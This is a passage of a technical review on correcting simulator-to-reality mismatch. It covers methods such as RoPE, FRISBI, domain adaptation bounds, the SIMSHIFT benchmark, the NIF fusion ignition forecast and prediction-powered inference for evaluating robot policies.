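In its standard form, RoPE also has to use all the simulations equally over the whole batch, so the estimates for the batch average out to the prior. Suppose the prior has an average of 10 and a faulty sensor's readings of many objects average 12. RoPE's estimates will average 10, which removes the average offset even without any pairs. But if the objects in this batch really average 12, the estimates will still average 10, and the matching will introduce an average error of 2.

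### How well RoPE worked

Wehenkel and colleagues tested RoPE on six tasks. In four, a more complicated simulator stood in for reality. The other two used laboratory equipment whose settings the researchers knew exactly.

| Task | Data | Hidden quantities | What the simulator leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour growth | Cell counts and distances | Three cell-development rates | Loss of cancer cells too close to their parent |
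| Epidemic | Summary of infection counts | Infection and recovery rates | Late reporting at weekends |
| Pendulum | Positions over 10 seconds | Frequency and amplitude | Friction |
| Blood flow | Pressure waves at the wrist | Volume per heartbeat and duration of ejection | Differences in artery length |
| Light tunnel (real) | Camera images | Colour of a lamp and dimming by filters | The camera's response to colour, among other effects |
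| Wind tunnel (real) | Air-pressure curves | Angle of a hatch | Much of the complex airflow |

They used between 10 and 1,000 pairs and tested the methods on 2,000 other observations with known true values. One score measured how much probability each method assigned to the true value. The other compared the stated coverage of each method's intervals with their actual coverage, averaged over all interval levels. This second score is zero for perfect coverage and 0.5 if the intervals never contain the true value.

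RoPE was the only method that consistently gave estimates narrower than the prior while keeping its coverage about right or slightly cautious, even with very few pairs. As the number of pairs grew, a network trained on the pairs alone (the real-only baseline) and one trained jointly on pairs and simulations matched or beat RoPE's accuracy on most tasks, but both still tended to be overconfident. On the light tunnel, RoPE remained the best even with the largest set of pairs. In the epidemic task, the network trained only on simulations did best, so the error from late weekend reports hardly mattered.

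Fine-tuning the encoder without the matching step did poorly on every task except the epidemic one. Matching without fine-tuning did about as well as the full method for tumour growth, blood flow and the wind tunnel. Therefore, much of RoPE's success in those three tasks came from the unlabelled batch and a correct prior, and the known pairs added little.

A batch is not always available, and a patient's result shouldn't depend on who else is in it. Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues (2025) found that RoPE was consistently overconfident when applied to one new observation at a time. Their paper, *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, introduces FRISBI, a version of RoPE that learns the matching in advance from pairs and unlabelled real observations together, then handles each new case on its own.

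Senouf and colleagues tested FRISBI on hospital recordings from 350 patients, estimating heart rate and the amount of blood pumped per minute from blood pressure. With 200 pairs, it gave the true values more probability than any other method, including RoPE. They describe it as slightly overconfident, with a coverage score below 0.2. A score near 0.2 would mean that, averaged over all confidence levels, the intervals contained the reference value almost 20 percentage points less often than stated. However, the hospital's reference values also contain errors, which can make intervals that contain the true value appear to miss it.

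RoPE also did badly in a test by other researchers. *MA-SBI* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reimplemented RoPE from its published description and gave it 500 pairs on an artificial problem. A classifier could tell RoPE's results from the correct posterior about 90 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. The batch contained only 12 observations, far fewer than in the original tests. But with 200, the figure fell only to about 86 percent, so batch size explains only a small part of the failure.

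### Correcting the estimate itself

RoPE assumes that a real observation contains no information about θ beyond what the matching simulated observation contains. This assumption can protect against misleading patterns. When Wehenkel and colleagues turned the real light-tunnel images upside down, RoPE's results barely changed, because the simulator draws a plain hexagon that looks the same either way up. The real-only and jointly trained networks did worse, probably because they had learned details of the real images that no longer applied.

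The same assumption is a disadvantage if the simulator omits something informative. Ruhlmann and colleagues give the example of a simulator whose output depends on one hidden quantity while the real data depend on two. We can't learn much about the second quantity from any weighted average of the simulator's results.

Their own method, first released in 2025, avoids the assumption with two corrections. One network changes the real observation into something the simulator might have produced, and the original simulation-trained network uses the result to propose values of θ. Another network then moves the proposed values towards the true ones.

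Both corrections use flow matching. For the second, the training program takes a proposed value θ₀ and the true value θ₁ from a pair, picks a random point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict the difference θ₁ − θ₀ from that point and the real observation. To correct a new estimate, the program moves a proposed value in small steps in the direction the network predicts. If the sensor network's proposals lie around 12 and the true values around 10, the correction network learns to lower the proposals by about 2. The correction can vary with the observation, unlike a fixed offset.

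An artificial test measured how much the second correction helps. When the simulated data contained everything relevant, a classifier could tell the results from correct ones 58 percent of the time with both corrections and 61 percent with only the first. When the real data also depended strongly on θ in a way that the simulator missed, the figures were 77 and 86 percent. The second correction helped more in that case, but 1,000 pairs were not enough to make the results correct.

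Ruhlmann and colleagues also compared the full method with RoPE, a real-only network, and a network pretrained on simulations and fine-tuned on the pairs. They used 50,000 simulations, 10 to 1,000 pairs and four tasks: an artificial one with normal distributions, the pendulum and both tunnels. Their method was generally the most accurate, and its advantage on the two real tasks was clearest with few pairs. On the pendulum, the fine-tuned network estimated the frequency well but the amplitude badly with only 10 or 50 pairs. Friction makes the swings smaller without much affecting their timing, so leaving it out of the simulations distorted the amplitude estimates but barely affected the frequency estimates.

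The results for coverage were weaker. Ruhlmann and colleagues applied the counting test from simulation-based calibration to real observations with known true values, so that the test could detect a wrong simulator. On the artificial task, RoPE had better coverage than their method when there were few pairs, but its coverage hardly improved with more pairs. They attribute this to RoPE's tendency to stay close to the prior. On the wind tunnel, every method still had incorrect coverage with 1,000 pairs.

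They suggest that the task may be too hard or that 1,000 test cases may be too few. Too few cases would normally hide a fault, so the first explanation seems more likely. The result also looks less favourable to RoPE than the original wind-tunnel test did, possibly because the earlier score averaged over all interval levels, which lets intervals that are too narrow at some levels cancel out others that are too wide.

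### What the corrections assume about future data

All these methods learn how reality differed from the simulator when someone collected the pairs. If the sensor's offset later drifts from 2 to 3, the corrected estimate will be wrong by 1, or four of its stated standard deviations. The engineer can't detect the drift from the old pairs, and so has to keep measuring new objects with known values.

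The pairs should also span the cases in which people will use the method. Wehenkel and colleagues took light-tunnel pairs from a narrower range of colours than the test images. With more than 10 pairs, coverage over the whole test set remained good and RoPE still improved on the prior. But its colour estimates were much less accurate for images unlike those in the pairs, which the overall coverage score did not show. Wehenkel and colleagues did not test pairs that don't overlap with the future cases at all, but they expect the matching would then fail visibly, by returning something close to the prior.

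RoPE also needs a suitable prior. A second version of the method can ignore some of the simulations, which helps when the real values occupy only part of the assumed range, but not when they lie outside it. Ruhlmann and colleagues simulated the wind tunnel only with hatch angles between 10 and 20 degrees, while the real angles ran from 0 to 45. RoPE did not improve with more pairs, since it can only average the distributions it learned from the simulations. The flow-matching method improved because it can move estimates beyond the simulated range.

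Wehenkel and colleagues estimated at most four hidden quantities at a time. They expect that estimating more would require more pairs to fine-tune the encoder and larger batches to find good matches. Testing the estimates also uses up pairs, and few projects have 2,000 to spare.

For some hidden quantities, such as the density of the universe, there are no pairs of real measurements and independently known values. Ruhlmann and colleagues allow pairs from a more detailed simulator in such cases, but these can correct only the errors that the detailed simulator doesn't share.

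## Predicting conditions with few or no real measurements

Every correction described so far needs at least a few real cases with known answers. There are none for a turbine fault that has never occurred or a design that nobody has built. Simulation is most useful in these situations because it can supply as many examples as needed, but its errors are also hardest to find.

Such projects often have unlabelled data. A sensor may record a machine's vibration every second for years, but the recordings don't show whether a bearing was damaged. To find out, someone has to stop the machine and take it apart.

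### What unlabelled readings can reveal

Let x be a machine's sensor readings and y its true condition, healthy or faulty. The probability of meeting a particular combination of the two has two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor describes which readings occur, and the second describes what a reading implies about the machine. In covariate shift, only the first factor differs between simulation and reality. For example, the simulated pumps may have run at up to 3,000 revolutions per minute, while the real ones run at 3,600. In posterior drift, the second factor differs, so the same reading implies one thing in simulation and another in reality.

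Unlabelled readings are samples from p(x), so comparing them with simulated readings can reveal covariate shift. Expert augmentation remedies such a shift by simulating the missing range. But unlabelled readings contain no direct information about p(y | x).

In an invented example, simulated bearings have vibration levels spread evenly between 0 and 10, and those above 5 are damaged. Real bearings have the same spread of levels, but their mountings are looser than the simulator assumes, so healthy ones vibrate more and only those above 7 are damaged. Because the two sets of vibration readings have the same distribution, collecting more of them would not reveal the difference. A classifier trained on the simulations labels every bearing above 5 as damaged, so it misclassifies the 20 percent of real bearings between 5 and 7.

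### A bound on the error in a new domain

The best-known theory of this problem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier h from a chosen family, such as all possible alarm thresholds, their bound is

real error(h) ≤ simulated error(h) + ½·d + λ

The simulated error is the share of simulated machines that h gets wrong, and the simulator supplies all the labels needed to measure it.

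The divergence d measures how differently simulated and real readings are distributed. Any two classifiers from the family disagree at some rate on simulated readings and at some rate on real ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs of classifiers. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so researchers can estimate d from unlabelled readings, and the sampling error shrinks as the number of readings grows. In practice, they often train a classifier to tell simulated readings from real ones and use its success rate as a substitute for d.

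The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of simulated and real error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. It is small if one classifier works well on both simulated and real data. Estimating it requires real labels, because it includes the error on real machines. *DIRL* (2020), a paper on transferring robot skills from simulation, notes that researchers widely assume this term is small.

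In the bearing example, the simulated error of the threshold at 5 and d are both zero. Any threshold between 5 and 7 has a total error of 20 percent, so λ is 0.20. The bound is therefore 20 percent, which equals the real error, and all of it comes from λ, which the engineer can't measure. If the real levels were spread between 0 and 8 instead, half of d would be 0.20 and the bound would rise to 40 percent, while the real error would be 25 percent.

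The bound is an upper limit, so a large value doesn't mean that a model will fail. In the co-training experiments, simple classifiers could distinguish simulated from real robot data almost perfectly. A bound of this kind would then be close to 100 percent, yet the robots often succeeded.

A related bound in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides (Tian, 2024), separates the causes of error more clearly. It is the sum of the lowest possible error on real data, the error from learning from a limited number of simulations, a term for posterior drift and a term for covariate shift. Running more simulations reduces only the second term.

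### How aligning features can backfire

Since d is the part of the bound that unlabelled data can measure, many methods try to reduce it. They train an encoder, which turns readings into a list of numbers called features, together with a classifier that uses the features. The objective is

L = L(simulated) + κ·(distance between simulated and real features)

where κ sets the strength of the second term. One common version trains another network to guess whether features came from simulation or reality, and trains the encoder to make it fail. If the encoder succeeds completely, the features from the two sources have the same distribution.

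Matching simulated and real features can go badly wrong when faults are rare. Engineers usually simulate many faults, because a network learns little from a handful. Suppose 500 of 1,000 simulated machines are faulty, but only 50 of 1,000 real ones are. If training works perfectly, the classifier labels every simulated machine correctly, and the real features have the same distribution as the simulated ones. The classifier therefore labels 500 real machines as faulty, the same number as in the simulated set, although only 50 are.

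At best, those 500 include all 50 faulty machines, and the other 450 are false alarms. Both quantities the engineer can monitor are perfect, but the real error is at least 45 percent, compared with 5 percent from calling every machine healthy.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a general version of this result. With perfect alignment and no errors on simulated data, the error on real data must exceed half the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the simulated and real label frequencies. For the machines, this lower bound is only about 10 percent (with logarithms to base 2), so direct counting gives a much stronger result.

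The effect also appears in experiments. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes tests on images of digits in which accuracy on the new images rose quickly and then fell, while accuracy on the original images kept improving. The fall was larger when the digits' frequencies differed more between the two sets of images. Someone without labels for the new images would not know when to stop training.

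An engineer can match the frequencies by giving each simulated fault a tenth of its former weight and each simulated healthy machine 1.9 times its former weight, but this requires knowing the real fault rate. An engineer who guesses 10 percent when the true rate is 5 percent would still misclassify at least 5 percent of machines under perfect alignment, which is no better than calling them all healthy.

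Unlabelled data can help to estimate the rate, but only with an assumption about what faults look like. Suppose a certain vibration pattern appears in 90 percent of simulated faulty machines, 10 percent of simulated healthy ones and 14 percent of all real machines. If the pattern is equally common in real faulty and healthy machines, the fault rate π satisfies

0.90·π + 0.10·(1 − π) = 0.14

so π is 5 percent. But if real faults produce the pattern only half the time, the same 14 percent implies a fault rate of 10 percent. Without inspecting some machines, the engineer can't tell which is right.

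Even with the correct frequencies, alignment may not match faults with faults. If 5 percent of the real machines are healthy but run unusually hot, the encoder could match them to the simulated faults. The classifier would then raise 50 false alarms and miss all 50 real faults. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs an extreme case in which the features and the label frequencies both match exactly, but a classifier's error rates in the two domains add up to 100 percent, so one that is always right in the first domain is always wrong in the second.

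### What reviews of machine monitoring found

Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for detecting faults and predicting when machines will fail in *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back*. They note that industrial records may contain no examples of faulty or worn machines. Simulation can cover failures that are too rare or dangerous to produce, and it reduces the need for labelled field data. They list three main limitations: the simulator's accuracy limits how well the results transfer, differences from reality can cause negative transfer, and validation is complicated.

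Generative networks, which learn to produce new examples from existing ones, can also supply artificial faults, but Fink and colleagues point out that they pass on the biases of their training data. For example, a network trained on two kinds of bearing damage has no physical basis for producing a third.

The studies in which Braun and colleagues found better predictions concentrate on lithium-ion batteries and bearings, and most solve one specific problem. Both components are cheap enough for a laboratory to wear out or damage on purpose, so this evidence comes largely from machines for which engineers can get data on real failures. It is much weaker evidence about large turbines, for which an engineer would depend on simulated faults.

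Braun and colleagues also point out that simulated data only steer a network towards some solutions, whereas building a conservation law into its structure excludes any solution that violates it. A network trained on simulated faults can therefore still make physically impossible predictions for a fault outside the simulated range. The reviewers call for benchmarks that compare ways of adding physics, and for models that give uncertainty estimates with their predictions.

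### A benchmark for new designs

Engineers who replace a slow simulator with a fast neural network face a similar problem with new designs. A network trained on thin metal sheets, for example, may be needed to make predictions about thick ones. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) tested whether alignment helps on four tasks: rolling hot metal slabs, pressing sheet metal into shape, and designing electric motor rotors and heat sinks for electronics.

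For each task, the researchers split the range of one important design parameter into two non-overlapping parts, one familiar and one new. The networks received full simulation results for the familiar part, but only the design parameters for the new one. The researchers tried several network types and four alignment methods in 1,508 training runs. For each task, the table shows the network with the lowest error in the new range. Each cell gives the error without alignment and then with it. The last column gives the error in a quantity engineers care about, such as the stress through the middle of a metal sheet.

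| Task | Familiar range | New range | Engineering quantity, new range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.024 → 0.020 | 0.261 → 0.199 | 0.117 → 0.101 |
| Sheet forming | 0.067 → 0.053 | 0.072 → 0.055 | 0.032 → 0.132 |
| Electric motor | 0.059 → 0.044 | 0.057 → 0.043 | 0.044 → 0.040 |
| Heat sink | 0.428 → 0.315 | 0.490 → 0.365 | 0.023 → 0.030 |

Alignment reduced the average error in the new range by about a quarter in every task, but in sheet forming the error in the stress profile quadrupled. An engineer who chose a network by its average error would have picked a worse one for judging whether the sheet will crack.

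The reason for the improvement is also unclear. In three of the four tasks, the error fell by nearly the same proportion in the new range as in the familiar range, where there was no shift to correct. Only hot rolling had a clearly larger relative gain in the new range, at 24 percent compared with 17 percent in the familiar range. The alignment term may therefore have mostly reduced overfitting in general. Comparing it with an ordinary penalty of similar strength would help settle this.

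Performance in the familiar range was sometimes a very poor guide to performance in the new range. In hot rolling, two types of network had similar errors in the familiar range after alignment, 0.020 and 0.023, but their errors in the new range were 0.199 and 0.679.

Choosing the strength κ is difficult without labels, and Setinek and colleagues found that the choice may matter as much as alignment itself. One approach estimates the error in the new range by reweighting errors from the familiar one:

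error in new range = average of β(x)·(error at x) over the familiar range

where β(x) is how much more common the design x is in the new range. This is exact only if the same design always leads to the same result in both ranges and the familiar range includes every design in the new one. In *SIMSHIFT* the two ranges don't overlap, so the second condition fails for the design parameters. Simply picking the network with the lowest error in the familiar range was part of the best combination in 6 of 13 cases. The researchers identified those best combinations using the true results for the new range, so the reported gains are somewhat optimistic.

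All the data in *SIMSHIFT* come from simulators. The same equations produced the results in both ranges, so the benchmark tests covariate shift with no posterior drift. Success on these tasks is no evidence that a method can predict when a real sheet will tear if the simulator has the wrong friction law.

New conditions can be hard to predict even without that problem. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five large networks built to predict many kinds of physical system, again using only simulated data. In the hardest unfamiliar conditions, errors were seven to eight times as high as in familiar ones. Changing how much the system moved between frames worsened predictions far more than changing the complexity of its starting state. Pretraining made predictions worse in 37.5 percent of the combinations of network and physical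 system.

### Forecasting the first ignition

A forecast for a real fusion experiment is more encouraging. Simulations had often been too optimistic about the National Ignition Facility (NIF). *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning* reports that more than 120 experiments with frozen fuel over eight years produced far fewer neutrons than expected. None reached ignition, in which the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target.

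A shot in August 2021 came close, releasing 1.35 megajoules from a laser pulse of about 1.9 megajoules. Attempts to repeat it showed that the design was extremely sensitive to small differences in the capsule and the laser pulse. The designers then raised the laser energy to 2.05 megajoules and made the capsule thicker. On December 5, 2022, the new design released 3.15 megajoules.

*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecast of this result. The model combined simulations with data from past shots and put the chance of ignition at more than 70 percent, or 74 percent according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success—and It’s Actually Working*. The two 2021 fusion studies did not include such a forecast.

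Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, explain the method in slides for a conference talk:

1. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the earlier capsule, varying eight inputs that represent imperfections, such as uneven compression or capsule material mixing into the fuel. They trained a network to imitate the results, because the next step needs about a million evaluations.
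2. For each past shot, they searched for the imperfections that would reproduce the measured neutron yield, temperature and other outputs.
3. They combined the results for the August 2021 shot and its repeats into a probability distribution of imperfections.
4. They ran a few dozen simulations of the new design and fine-tuned the network on them. There could be as little as two weeks between receiving a design and having to make the forecast.
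5. They passed the distribution of imperfections through the fine-tuned network to get a range of possible energies. The share of that range above the laser energy is the probability of ignition.

This method uses the simulator to predict the effect of the new design and the real shots to estimate how much can go wrong. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to the energies of past shots could not account for a thicker capsule or a stronger pulse.

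The prediction depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that imperfections in the new design vary as they did in the old one. Fully describing how eight inputs vary together takes 36 numbers, and the slides name only four shots of the old design, too few to determine those numbers alone. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, a talk abstract on the same work, accordingly lists expert judgement among the ingredients.

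The other assumption is that the simulator's errors have much the same effect in both designs. The second step attributes any shortfall in energy to imperfections, even if the cause is physics missing from the simulator. As with the simple machine, this compensation can work for a similar design but fail further from the measured range.

### Which probability came before the shot

The 74 percent figure dates from after the experiment. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, the team finished its analysis in late November 2022 and showed it to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. In that analysis, the chance of ignition was 50.2 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the August 2021 design.

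Other accounts agree. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* quotes the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, telling a press conference eight days after the shot that the predictions had indicated "a better than 50% chance". A talk announcement from Imperial College London gives around 50 percent a week beforehand, and the 2023 slides give 48 percent. Kelli Humbird, one of the forecasters, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics raised the figure from 50 to 70 percent.

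The abstract by Spears and colleagues is therefore misleading, because it says that a probability of more than 70 percent came "prior to the experiment". The increase that Gizmodo describes as an improvement in accuracy came after the team knew the result. The new physics may well be better, but showing that requires shots whose results the team did not know when it made the change.

The estimate for the older design also varies. It was 17.3 percent in the laboratory's account but 7 percent in the slides. Both versions favour the new design, but its estimated chance of ignition was about three times that of the older design in the laboratory's account and about seven times in the slides.

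### What one shot can show

The forecast made before the shot was an achievement. The design team used traditional methods to design the shot and machine learning only to predict its outcome, so the forecast was a separate check on the design. It was also the first time the model's predicted probability of ignition had exceeded 50%.

But one shot could not have shown a forecast of 50 percent to be wrong, since the forecast would have looked just as reasonable if the shot had not ignited. The result is modest evidence against the view that the new design was no better than the old one, because ignition was 2.9 times as probable at 50.2 percent as at 17.3 percent. The same measure would favor a reckless forecast of 90 percent over the team's by a factor of 1.8.

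The predicted energy is a more demanding test than the yes-or-no question. Brian Spears, who led the work, recalled that the measured value fell near the upper end of the range to which the model gave a 50 percent probability. Measurements should fall within such ranges half the time if the ranges are right, and more often if they are too wide. Estimating how often they do, to within about 10 percentage points, would take about 25 shots. The facility makes a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, according to Humbird, and their designs keep changing.

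In the laboratory's account, she says that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". The team then forecast more shots, which Kustowski and colleagues describe as the beginning of a validation set. According to their slides, later shots with the 2.05-megajoule design agreed with the predictions. This agreement is better evidence than the first success, although the later shots were much closer to ones the team had already seen.

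The slides also include forecasts that a few shots could refute. For three untested designs with a new type of capsule, the predicted chances of ignition were 74, 83 and 93 percent. If the 93 percent figure is right and the shots are independent, three shots of that design would produce two or more failures about 1.4 percent of the time.

Repeated shots matter because the same design can give very different results. In April 2025 the facility retested a target design that had released 5 megajoules, and this time it released a record 8.6. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and improved laser delivery.

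## Checking performance with few real tests and many simulated ones

The ignition team can check its forecasts only a couple of dozen times a year. Robot researchers can run more tests, but someone has to set up and supervise each one, and a small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often a robot succeeds. According to *RoboLab* (2026), which tests robot policies in simulation, if a policy succeeds about half the time, 10 trials give a 95 percent interval of roughly ±30 percentage points around its measured success rate. With 100 trials, the interval is still about ±10 points.

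Simulated trials cost far less than real ones, but their success rates seldom match. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) copied a low-cost robot arm and its surroundings in a simulator, then ran the same five policies in both settings. The simulator ranked the policies correctly but overestimated every success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Other simulators underestimate success. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points below the real ones, and in *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes in every real trial but in only 34 percent of simulated ones. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction and have to measure the size and direction of the bias with real tests of the policy they are evaluating.

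### How the bias cancels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. In a robot test, a case might be a certain mug at a certain place on the table. The tester simulates many cases and runs a few cases both in the simulator and on the real robot. The estimate of the real success rate is

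estimate = (average simulated score over many cases) + (average real-minus-simulated score over the paired cases)

If the simulator overstates the success rate by 15 points, the first term is 15 points too high and the second averages −15. These cancel, so the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the simulator is. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

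A later version, from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, adds a tuning factor λ for how far to trust the simulator:

estimate = (real average) + λ·(simulated average over many cases − simulated average over the paired cases)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 31 of 50 real trials, or 62 percent. In the simulator it succeeds in 39 of the same 50 cases, or 78 percent, and in 75 percent of 10,000 other cases. The 50 cases were slightly easier than average for the simulated robot, and probably for the real one too. Subtracting the full 3-point difference (λ = 1) lowers the estimate from 62 to 59 percent, while λ = 0.34 lowers it to 61 percent. The simulator affects these estimates only through the difference between its two success rates, so they would not change if it were 10 points more optimistic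 on every case.

The best mixing weight for the lake temperatures depended on the size of the simulator's bias, which is hard to measure with few records. Here the bias cancels, and the best λ depends on how closely simulated and real scores rise and fall together from case to case:

λ = ρ · (standard deviation of real scores) / (standard deviation of simulated scores)

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores on the same case. This holds when simulated cases far outnumber real ones.

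### What a correlated simulator is worth

With the best λ and plenty of simulations, the standard error of the estimated success rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) · √(1 − ρ²)

where p is the true success rate and n is the number of real trials. The table applies the formula to a robot whose true success rate is 60 percent.

| Test | Standard error | Worth this many real trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials only | 6.9 points | 50 |
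| 50 paired trials, correlation 0.3 | 6.6 points | 55 |
| 50 paired trials, correlation 0.8 | 4.2 points | 139 |
| 10,000 simulated trials, no correction | 0.4 points | – |

The estimate in the last row has by far the smallest standard error but is the least accurate. If the simulated success rate is 75 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 74 to 76 percent, and running more simulations only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

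When real and simulated scores are only weakly correlated, trusting the simulator fully (λ = 1) makes the estimate less precise. At a correlation of 0.3, it raises the standard error from 6.9 to 7.7 points, so the 50 pairs give only as much precision as 40 real trials alone. As the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) explains, the original formula helps only if the real-minus-simulated differences vary less than the real scores do. The best λ in this case is 0.34, which gives the small gain shown in the table.

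A correlation of 0.8 can be impossible to reach when both the simulator and the real test record only success or failure. Formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) imply a maximum of 0.71 when the real success rate is 60 percent and the simulated rate is 75 percent. The 50 pairs are then worth at most 100 real trials. A higher correlation requires graded scores from the simulator, such as the share of successes in repeated runs of the same case.

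Chance in the real trials also limits how much simulation can help. If the robot succeeds 90 percent of the time in half the cases and 30 percent in the rest, even a perfect simulator can't predict which individual attempts will fail. With one simulated run per case, the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.38, and the 50 pairs give as much precision as 58 real trials. Averaging many simulated runs of each case raises the correlation to 0.61 and the equivalent number of real trials to 80.

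The tester also has to estimate λ from the same few pairs. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can add more error than the simulator removes. For normally distributed scores, the method beats real data alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 with 50 pairs and 0.35 with 10. By the paper's formula, 50 pairs at a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 127 real trials instead of 139.

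The usual interval calculation ignores this added error. It always gives a narrower interval than real data alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. In a test on protein data with 20 real labels, these intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, less often than intervals from the real labels alone. Estimating λ on one half of the pairs and applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves, restored the coverage.

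In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two robots and found very different correlations between simulated and real results. The first was a self-driving car, for which they used a simulator that reconstructed recorded road scenes. They measured the car's distance to the nearest vehicle at 138 intersections, both in reality and in simulation, and simulated 781 more. The correlation was 0.995, and combining the 138 pairs with the extra simulations gave an estimate as precise as 807 real measurements would have given. Even a perfect simulator would have raised that number only to 919, the 138 paired cases plus the 781 simulated ones.

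For a four-legged walking robot, the correlation between real and simulated speed errors was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by only 0.3 percent. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They estimated that the gain was equivalent to 38 percent more real tests, but that figure doesn't count the 50 pairs used for training. The variance fell by only 6 percent, equivalent to about 6 percent more tests.

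Many robotics papers report a different correlation, calculated across policies. In *SimFoundry*'s dish-stacking task, this correlation was 0.88 for three policies, although the simulator understated the success of each by at least 36 points. A high value means the simulator can help choose between policies. It doesn't show whether the simulator can predict which cases a given policy will fail, and λ depends on that.

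### SureSim

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a real robot arm and called the method SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulations, they took more than 2,100 other objects from an existing library.

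They tested two policies. The first had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could do the same with other objects. The second was π0, a large general-purpose policy that they had fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box. Each real attempt scored between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

To pair the real and simulated trials, the researchers placed the same object at the same starting point in both and used the same random seed for the policy. For each real starting point, they also ran simulations from 20 other points within a two-centimetre square around it and averaged the scores. Averaging gives the graded simulated score needed for a high correlation.

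| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real-minus-simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting points | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting points | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulations gave 90 percent intervals averaging 0.16 in width, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. The large-sample formula suggests the same scores should save nearly half the real trials. SureSim saved less, probably because its intervals are guaranteed for any number of trials and so must allow for extreme corrections.

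On the three easier starting points, π0 had an average real score of 0.98. It rarely failed, and its few real failures were unrelated to the simulated ones. This is a problem for certifying very reliable robots, because real tests reveal least about rare failures and the simulator may add nothing.

Because the real robot's true average score is unknown, Badithela and colleagues checked coverage by treating one version of the simulator as reality and changing the lighting in another. They also ran tests on artificial numbers with a known average. SureSim's intervals had the promised coverage in the artificial tests. Luo and colleagues' method sometimes gave narrower intervals, but in those cases they contained the true average too rarely.

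Changing how trials are scored may save more real trials than using a simulator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison in which establishing a difference between policies took 80 trials scored as success or failure, but only 18 scored by progress on the task.

### Conditions for a valid correction

The paired cases must be a random sample of the conditions of use. Suppose a simulator overstates success by 5 points for small objects and by 25 for large ones, and the robot will handle both equally often. If the simulated success rate is 75 percent, the right correction is −15 points and the real rate is 60 percent. If the tester uses only small objects in the real trials, the correction is −5 points and the estimate is 70 percent. The interval does not reflect this error, because it measures only the scatter among the sampled cases. Luo and colleagues note that testers of real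 vehicles often favour interesting or dangerous situations, which also makes the sample non-random but can bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

The extra simulated cases must come from the same population as the paired ones. SureSim met this condition only approximately. In the π0 test with four starting points, the simulated score averaged 0.82 for the photographed objects and 0.77 for the library objects. The formula adjusts for this gap as if the photographed objects were easier, lowering the estimate from the measured 0.825 to about 0.78. This adjustment is correct if the library represents the objects the robot will meet, but it introduces an error of nearly 5 points if the library's 3D models are simply harder to grasp. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

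The real tests used to correct a simulator's predictions should also not have been used to calibrate it. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) showed why with a model of house prices. When they trained the model partly on the same houses they used to correct it, some of the 90 percent intervals contained the true value only about half the time. The model's errors were unusually small on the houses it was trained on, so the correction was too small for the rest. An engineer who calibrates a simulator on 50 real trials and then uses those trials to correct its predictions makes the same mistake.

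Song and colleagues recommend publishing the real-only estimate next to the combined one. They also warn that a narrower interval is no evidence that the predictions are accurate. A simulator that adds 15 points to every graded score correlates perfectly with reality and makes the interval very narrow, although it is wrong in every case. Prediction-powered inference removes the simulator's bias from the test result but leaves the simulator unchanged. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recommends that papers reporting simulated results state how many paired real trials exist, if any.

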